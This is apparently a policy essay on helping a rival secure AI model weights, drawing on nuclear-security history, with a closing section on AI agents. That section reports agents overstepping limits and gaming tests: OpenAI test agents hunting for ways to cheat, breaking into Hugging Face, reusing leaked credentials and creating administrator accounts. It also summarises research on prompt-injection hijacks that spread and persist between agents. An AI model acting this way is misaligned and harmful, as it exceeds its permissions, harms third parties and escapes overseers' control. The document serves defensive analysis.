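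The others may therefore gain by paying for that party's share. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) describes a model with two countries, each willing to spend a fraction *a* of its wealth on protection. The richer country benefits from giving aid if the poorer one has less than *a*/(1 + *a*) of their combined wealth. If *a* is a half, the cutoff is a third. Suppose the poorer country has 20 out of 100. Without aid it spends 10 on protection, and the richer country has no reason to spend more. If the richer country gives it about 13, both spend about 17, and the richer one is better off even after giving the aid.

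A leading AI developer is rarely poor, though, so an observer may have more to offer in knowledge than in money.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a worried islander could build a dyke around all of his own land and ignore his neighbours. The equivalent for an observer is resilience at home, such as hospitals that can run offline. Brooks also shows that two people who divide a square island equally need four sides of dyke to protect it together, but five if one of them also walls off his half. Similarly, better security at one careless developer protects every country that a thief might attack, whereas each country has to harden its own hospitals.

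### Condemn, strike or assist

In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) modelled what the United States could do about a country that defies it and builds nuclear weapons. It could keep condemning the programme and withholding help, hoping that the country gives up. It could attack, or it could accept the weapons and help make them safe. They start from the premise that denying such countries critical materials makes those that go ahead more likely to build unsafe arsenals.

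In their models, the right choice depends on whether the United States is a purist, which opposes proliferation on principle, or a pragmatist. It also depends on the other country's size, friendliness to the United States and tolerance for risk. The last factors are whether the country has a weapon yet and whether it has begun or finished deploying its weapons.

An observer that accepts a rival's AI system is already a pragmatist about that system. The stage of development matters for AI too, though Feaver and Niou did not write about AI. Before a model exists, a strike on the rival could prevent it from being built. Once the model runs in many datacenters, a strike achieves less and help with security may achieve more. Denying a rival security technology could also backfire, as it did with nuclear weapons. If a government stops a rival from buying chips that shield model weights, the rival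 may use less secure ones.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case, in which each side tries to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever kind of country North Korea is. An early offer of help could therefore be a mistake, because it suggests that the United States would tolerate the weapons. A careless AI developer might similarly spend less on security if it expected a foreign government to pay. The government could reduce this problem by matching the developer's spending instead of replacing it.

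### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied forces had access to some of the weapons and might have used them without permission.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to lock its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American precautions in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear of them. The Soviet Union did install its own locking devices, but it is not known how much American advice contributed. Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep the weapons out of the hands of disobedient officers.

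The first American locks on nuclear weapons were fairly simple, and another country's engineers could design one after hearing the idea. Later locks were much harder to explain safely because designers built them deep into the warhead, so that a thief could not bypass the lock without ruining the weapon. A full description would have revealed how the warhead worked.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

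In November 1991, three months after the coup against Gorbachev, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades the Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on this work, and the departments of Energy and State paid for related programmes.

The money helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had returned all the warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. These best-known results mostly concern disarmament. An observer that accepts a rival's AI system would learn more from the programme's work on preventing theft, which improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and paid for hundreds of train shipments of warheads to safer places or to be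 dismantled.

Theft of nuclear material was a real danger. In 1992 an engineer at a factory in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The factory did not notice, and the police caught him by chance. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, think American cooperation with Russia was instrumental in reducing such dangers. Hecker led one of the American laboratories involved, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. No government has confirmed the theft of a Soviet warhead, though there might have been none even without the programme.

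Russian officers would not let Americans into the most sensitive sites, so at some of them the Pentagon had to deliver fences and sensors for the Russians to install. Some of this equipment sat unused for years. The Pentagon also spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the West. By then it could pay its own guards. Russia had accepted help when it was poor and disorganised, and neither the United States nor China is in that position today.

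### Aid to Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the US government had secretly spent almost $100 million helping to secure them. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training for Pakistani staff.

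Pakistan would not show the Americans its sites, so they could not fully check how it used the equipment. It also suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. Some American officials thought sharing the locks would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt more confident of controlling them.

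The aid did not win Pakistan's trust, since Pakistan reportedly still moved weapons through ordinary traffic to hide them from the Americans. But the goggles and training may have helped its guards.

### Why experts need to know each other

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, asks in "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024) why the United States shared technology for nuclear safety and security with some rivals and not with others. He argues that a country can share a simple technology as a general idea, but sharing a complex one requires close contact between experts. Much of the knowledge needed to make a complex device work is practical and hard to write down, so engineers have to explain it in person, answer questions and watch what the other side does. Unless the two sides already trust each other, this is difficult to do without giving away secrets.

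Ding studies American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. In the 1960s, the United States could pass the basic idea of the lock to the Soviet Union with little contact. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on more complex problems, building on relationships between their laboratories. Such relationships with China and Pakistan were weak, and cooperation on locks made much less progress, although there were good reasons to share.

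Four cases with the same donor can't settle the question. Scientists also usually meet more often when their governments get on better, so it is hard to tell how much the contact itself mattered. Still, the Pakistani case supports Ding's argument, because Washington had a strong motive to help and was willing to pay.

The history of U.S. nuclear cooperation with China suggests how easily contact can end. It began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer eager to learn, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The two countries' weapons laboratories set up a joint programme in 1995. According to Brandt and Hecker, its first substantial project demonstrated ways to protect and track nuclear material at a civilian site in China. Then a congressional commission led by Christopher Cox alleged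 that China was using the programme to spy. Independent experts disputed the allegation, but China's weapons scientists suspended direct work with the American laboratories.

Some civilian cooperation survived, including help protecting the 2008 Beijing Olympics against radioactive attacks. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran another programme with Chinese experts, and Brandt and Hecker describe how it avoided sensitive technology. The participants worked out how terrorists might attack and what a security system would have to do, then left each country to build its own system. This was possible because China could by then build whatever it thought essential.

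The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI held unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts outside Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026, in a series that began in 2018. The experts discussed using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites, the security of new kinds of reactor, and stronger norms against state attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The security of AI models was not among the published themes. But people who have spent years discussing how to guard dangerous material without revealing secrets would be useful in talks about guarding model weights.

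### When help removes the reason to strike

In the earlier threshold example, a strike looked better than waiting if the risk of compromise was above about 29 per cent. If the five-year risk is 41 per cent and the observer's help cuts it by 40 per cent, it falls to about 25 per cent, which is below that threshold. With the same help, a strike would look better than waiting only if the original risk were above about 48 per cent.

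If the observer helps, its expected loss over the five years is 74 plus any loss from giving the help, compared with 97 if it strikes. Helping is therefore better if giving the help adds less than about 23 to the expected loss.

If the help has a 50% chance of failing completely, but the observer can tell whether it failed and strike afterwards, the average loss is about 85 plus the cost of the help. Helping is then still worth trying if it costs less than about 12. This calculation ignores the risk of a theft in the meantime. If the holder accepts help but refuses all inspection, the observer can't tell whether security has improved and remains nearly as worried as before.

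The effect of a subsidy also depends on who is likely to steal the AI system. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain. Otherwise, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. A modest subsidy could therefore make a large difference against a criminal gang that is only just willing to attack, but it would do little against a leading state that would spend almost anything to get the system.

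### What an observer can safely share

RAND warns that much research on AI safety also helps developers build more capable systems. A test of a model's hacking ability could be used to train it to hack, and research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. RAND therefore thinks the United States would be safer discussing non-technical matters with China, such as risk management and incident reporting. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations in force in early 2025 required in some form.

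Helping a rival protect its model weights is less likely than other security help to make its AI more capable, because stricter limits on who can copy the weights don't improve the model. The danger is more often that the help reveals how to attack the donor, so the donor could start with the kinds of help that reveal the least.

*Standards* are the safest kind of help to give. An observer can tell a rival how few people should have access to the weights, how often to test the defences and what to record, without revealing how its own developers do these things. RAND's security levels, for example, are already public. But a published standard is little help to a developer that lacks the skill to meet it.

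*Threat warnings* can be more useful, but may expose a spy or reveal that a message was intercepted. The observer can withhold its source, for example by telling the holder only which account to close, but the holder then has less reason to believe the warning. Russia has acted on some American warnings about terrorism and dismissed others. In December 2017 President Putin thanked President Trump for information that had helped to stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 Putin dismissed public Western warnings as blackmail, three days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

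*Software flaws* are riskier to disclose, because the rival could use a flaw against the observer before everyone has fixed it. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, which may give the government's hackers a head start. The observer can reduce this risk by telling the software's maker first and warning the rival once a fix is ready. If the flaw exists only in the rival's own software, the observer can tell the rival immediately and loses only its own ability to exploit the flaw.

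*Hardware designs* vary most in how much help a rival would need to use them. A device that limits how much data leaves a datacenter is simple to describe, so a competent rival could build one from a short specification. A chip that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs is much more complex. On Ding's argument, the rival's engineers would need long contact with the chip's designers, who might teach them a lot about making advanced AI chips. An observer could reasonably share the first design but not the second.

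### Joint shutdown after a breach

An observer and a holder could also agree in advance what each will do if someone breaks in. In a comparable 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. The side whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

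No such agreement appears to exist for AI systems, but one could work as follows:

1. Either side reports a suspected theft or takeover through a channel that both have tested, with a code to show that the message is genuine.
2. The holder cuts the affected datacenter's outside connections for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, while its staff check the logs.
3. If they find an intruder, the holder replaces the passwords and encryption keys and suspends the system wherever the intruder could reach it.
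4. If weights have left, both sides ask cloud companies to look for the stolen copy, and the observer starts repairing the weaknesses that a thief could exploit.
5. The holder restores service once it has met conditions that both sides agreed beforehand.

The holder would operate the switch itself, which makes the arrangement easier to accept than one that lets a foreign power into its network. But the holder could also refuse to use the switch when it is needed. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could carry the messages if both governments gave their developers clear orders on how to respond to them.

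Because a short pause does little harm, a warning too weak to justify a strike could still justify a pause. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1, on the same scale as the other losses, and interrupts a theft three times in ten. If a theft causes the observer an average loss of 300, as in the threshold example, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 1 per cent. The invented warning system described earlier would raise about three alarms a year, most of them false. Pausing for each alarm would take the holder's system offline for about three hours a year, an inconvenience to its customers that is worth accepting to avoid a war.

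A rival could abuse the procedure by sending false alarms to interrupt the holder's work, so the holder might allow only a few unexplained shutdown requests a year. A longer shutdown would need better evidence, especially if hospitals or power grids depended on the system. If the thief has already copied the weights, the joint search would be the most useful part of the agreement.

### Objections to helping

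Critics of Nunn–Lugar argued that American money freed Russia to spend more on new weapons. An AI developer could likewise spend what it saves on security on more capable models. In the example, help reduced the risk to 25 per cent. If the savings also made the system capable of 16 per cent more harm, the threshold for a strike would fall to 25 per cent too, and a strike would again be close to worthwhile. However, advice provides no money to redirect, and a small security grant would make little difference to the budget of a company that spends billions on chips.

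In Lei and colleagues' theory, giving equipment instead of cash often makes no difference, because a recipient that gets a free fence spends less on its own fences. They tested this on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in pairs as a richer and a poorer country. When the richer player started with 8.25 units and the poorer with 1.75, gifts in kind produced more of the shared good than cash did. When they started with 6.25 and 3.75, cash produced more. The richer players tended to choose gifts in kind in both situations. Students in a laboratory are a weak guide to how governments behave, but donors may well prefer to give equipment even where it does less good.

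A donor that explains how to protect a model may reveal how it protects its own. The United States partly avoided this problem when it secretly helped France with nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Richard Ullman's "The Covert French Connection" (1989) reports that French scientists explained what they planned to do and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This "negative guidance" gave away less than handing over designs would have. France was an ally, though, and a rival might not want to describe its defences even to get help improving them.

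RAND also raises the concern that safety technology could act like better seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. A government that trusts the security of its AI might use it in more weapons. Help with security could also protect a rival's dangerous lead. A state that accepts its rival having the system today may fear that rival in five years, after an election or a breakthrough, and it cannot take back the security methods it shared. It could keep some ability to interrupt the system by helping only with measures against copying and hijacking.

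The holder may refuse the help because it suspects a Trojan horse, as Pakistan did. The best answer is to share designs that the holder can check and build for itself. The United States did something similar in the late 1990s, when it held an open competition for a new encryption standard. Experts from many countries tried to break the entries, and a design by two Belgian cryptographers won. Anyone can study the algorithm and write their own program for it, so users need not trust American software. A published design for a device that limits outgoing data could win trust in the same way, and the holder could buy the parts from a country that both sides trust.

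The observer's intelligence service may want to put a back door in the equipment it offers. If the holder found the back door, it would probably reject the observer's later help too, including a true warning that thieves were copying the system's weights.

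## When the parties are AI agents

Some AI agents already exchange messages and files, assign each other tasks and give each other access to tools without a person in between. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond, sorts the ways these interactions can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors. At least three of these matter when one agent fears that an outsider will hijack another: network effects, commitment and trust, and multi-agent security.

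### A hijack as a change of values

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent buys medicines from a warehouse's sales agent. One tries to save the hospital money and the other tries to make a profit, but the hospital's agent keeps buying because the sales agent has always delivered what it promised. Then a criminal gets the sales agent to take payments for medicines that don't exist. The sales agent has the same name, software and good record as before, but its behaviour now serves the criminal's goals. If an agent's values are simply the goals its behaviour serves, an outsider has suddenly changed the sales agent's values.

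Patell and Guest's type shift problem fits this case closely, because their formula also includes the chance that an acceptable party becomes a dangerous one. But when a state's AI system is hijacked, the state often survives and can help end the hijack. Here the hijacked sales agent is itself the party that the hospital's agent accepted, so the hospital's agent can't rely on it to admit the hijack. The warehouse can still reset the sales agent if someone there notices the hijack.

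An agent's goals can change without a hijack. The warehouse may install a new model that drives a harder bargain, which is more like an election than a coup. Persuasion is harder to classify. If another agent convinces an agent to drop its task because whales matter more, a message has changed its goals, as can happen in a hijack. The hospital's agent can mostly leave the classification to the warehouse and ask only whether the new behaviour threatens the hospital.

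Hijacking an agent can take very little effort. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and a stranger's document as text, and it sometimes follows instructions hidden in the document as if they came from the operator. The takeover may end with the conversation, but *AgentWorm* (2026) describes how it can last longer if the agent saves the hidden instructions in a file that it loads at every start.

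### How a compromise spreads

A hijacked agent can pass the hijack on to agents that the intruder has never contacted. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and private settings. Each setting had 3 to 12 people, and each person had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message each other and only read and wrote files that their users exchanged. The researchers planted hostile instructions in one file and followed the results for 10 to 20 time steps. They also ran tests with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three planted files.

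| Model | Assistants that took on the planted goal | Runs in which it spread beyond the planted file's readers | Assistants reached in the larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 90–100% |

In the larger tests, more than half of the hijacked assistants didn't pass the goal on, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. One file kept hijacking new readers for 41 time steps. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file it reads can hijack it again.

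The attack was hard to build. The researchers tuned it separately for each model and needed 4,002 development jobs to get it working on Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. The main version also required assistants that could contact an outside service, and a cautious company can forbid such contact. Without that service, the hostile text degraded as it passed from one assistant to the next.

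In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread goals by open persuasion. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project, gave one a belief to spread, then checked what the others had written in their memory files. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. All four authors have ties to Anthropic, though they have published their code.

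The belief seldom spread further when the first agent could reach only one teammate. In separate tests, agents met in pairs along a chain. Some beliefs survived ten meetings, though many became diluted. A brief warning in their instructions made the agents almost immune.

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a text that hijacks one copy will probably work on the others. Suppose that ten agents each face a 5 per cent annual risk of being hijacked. If their risks are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is hijacked in a given year, but practically no chance that all ten are. If they are copies and the same text works on all of them, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten are hijacked together. An observer surrounded by copies will see hijacks less often, but when one happens, the observer may have no unaffected neighbours to turn to. Every assistant in a *Share-Borne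 AI Virus* simulation ran on the same model, so the results may overstate how far a hijack would spread among agents running different models.

The observer may run on the same model as the agent it suspects. Reading the suspect's files is then dangerous, because the hijack spreads when they are read. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read an infected file adopted its goal 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Having a simple filter or a different model read the files would be safer.

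### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly real agents can act together. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. No hostile third party directed it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

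OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. But some of their tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked.

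When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway, partly to help their peers. METR describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident.

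A hijacker could exploit this willingness to help, since one useful discovery on the board redirected hundreds of agents within hours. However, these agents were instances of only two models and had similar goals, so agents with different values might be slower to join in. METR also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so its account of the agents' motives is less certain than its count of their messages.

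Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. One agent proposed a risky step on the board, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Defenders have to be fast too, and Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

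Stored secrets made the attack much easier. One agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. An agent that has stopped running can therefore still give access to an agent it never dealt with. Recovering from a hijack requires finding what the hijacked agent stored as well as resetting it.

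### Responses short of a strike

An observer that suspects a hijack has four main responses, of which only the last is a strike.

| Response | What it stops | What it misses | How easily the observer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing messages | New attempts to hijack the observer | Hostile text that the observer has already saved | At once |
| Quarantine | Contact between the suspect and other agents | Files that the suspect has already shared | Quickly, though work piles up meanwhile |
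| Revoking permissions | Use of the observer's tools, money and data | Powers that others have granted, and secrets the suspect has copied | Quickly, by issuing new credentials |
| Disabling the other agent | Whatever that copy of the agent does | Other copies, and agents that it has already hijacked | Only with the holder's help, from a clean backup |

An observer can refuse messages and revoke permissions it has granted without anyone's consent. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised its models were probably responsible. When some of the agents found their credentials no longer worked, they waited or reported the failure to the board. Hugging Face did not need to attack the agents or their owner. It had some luck, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running the day before the cutoff, for reasons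 METR could not determine.

In the earlier threshold example, a strike was better than doing nothing if the risk of compromise was above 29 per cent. Suppose the observer could instead impose a quarantine that lowers its payoff by 1 and removes half the risk. The strike is better than the quarantine only if the risk of compromise is above about 98 per cent. If the quarantine removes only a fifth of the risk, this threshold falls to 39 per cent.

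Reversible responses also suit cases where the evidence is poor. An off-the-shelf filter tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Disabling every agent such a filter flagged would be reckless, but holding back a file until someone has checked it does little harm. When agents act within seconds, the observer may have to respond before checking.

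Hijackers can use quarantine to exclude clean agents. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had adopted a harmful belief often discussed converting or "purging" the others, and one told its teammates to "functionally isolate" an agent that had not replied. If a group shuts out whichever agent most of its members accuse, hijackers who control the majority can remove the last clean agent. Quarantine should therefore require evidence that someone outside the group can check.

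The warehouse might agree in advance to let large customers pause its sales agent, much as two states might agree on a joint shutdown. Both agreements would have similar limits on false alarms.

These measures fail when a hijacked agent can hurt the observer without the observer's cooperation. If the agent runs the hospital's power supply, the hospital can't protect itself by ignoring the agent's messages. They also fail if a third company granted the dangerous permissions and will not withdraw them, or if the hijacked agent controls the system for revoking access.

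OpenAI nearly had that last problem. Its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and the later agents had found key material that let them make new administrator credentials. OpenAI reported that the whole model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. An outsider that disabled one hijacked agent could just as easily miss a second copy.

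An observer that cannot cut itself off from the other agent could defend disabling it on much the same grounds as interrupting a hijacked service whose developer ignores warnings. A brief interruption would often be enough.

### What agents can prove to each other

Computer programs can read each other's code, which gives them a kind of assurance that governments lack. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise cheats. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would detect the difference and cheat. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems discusses such strategies as part of the problem of making credible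 commitments.

This works because the code determines what the program will do. A modern agent's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read ordinary code, and from what the agent has recently read. Agents with different values would also usually fail a test for identical code. In theory, a program could instead cooperate with any program that it can prove will cooperate in return, but nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large language model.

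An agent could more easily prove which model it runs on, using the same remote attestation that a developer could offer a foreign government. This would expose a swapped model, but not the hijacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where hijacked and clean assistants ran on the same model and differed only in what they had read and saved.

OpenAI's agents tried the simpler method of signing their messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, but not whether someone had since hijacked the agent, because a hijacked agent keeps its key. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

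A fuller proof would have to cover the agent's instructions and memory. But the memory changes with every task, so there is no approved version to compare it with, and it may contain patients' names or trade secrets. A neutral machine could screen the memory and report only whether it passed. That would keep the contents private, but a pass would prove only that the screening found no problem.

An agent's holder could also let the observer run a copy of the agent with its current memory, which no government could do with its leaders. The hospital's agent could send the copy a thousand test orders before placing a real one. But a copy with a hidden trigger may behave well in every test, and the original may be hijacked by a message it reads a minute later. Anyone who has the copy can also search in private for text that hijacks it.

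Proof of what an agent cannot do is more useful, because it can remain true after a hijack. If the hospital's bank releases payment only after a pharmacist has confirmed the delivery, it matters much less whose goals the sales agent serves. Permissions that expire every hour unless the holder renews them would also limit the damage. The observer still has to check that the limits work, since OpenAI mistakenly thought it had cut its agents off from each other and from the internet.
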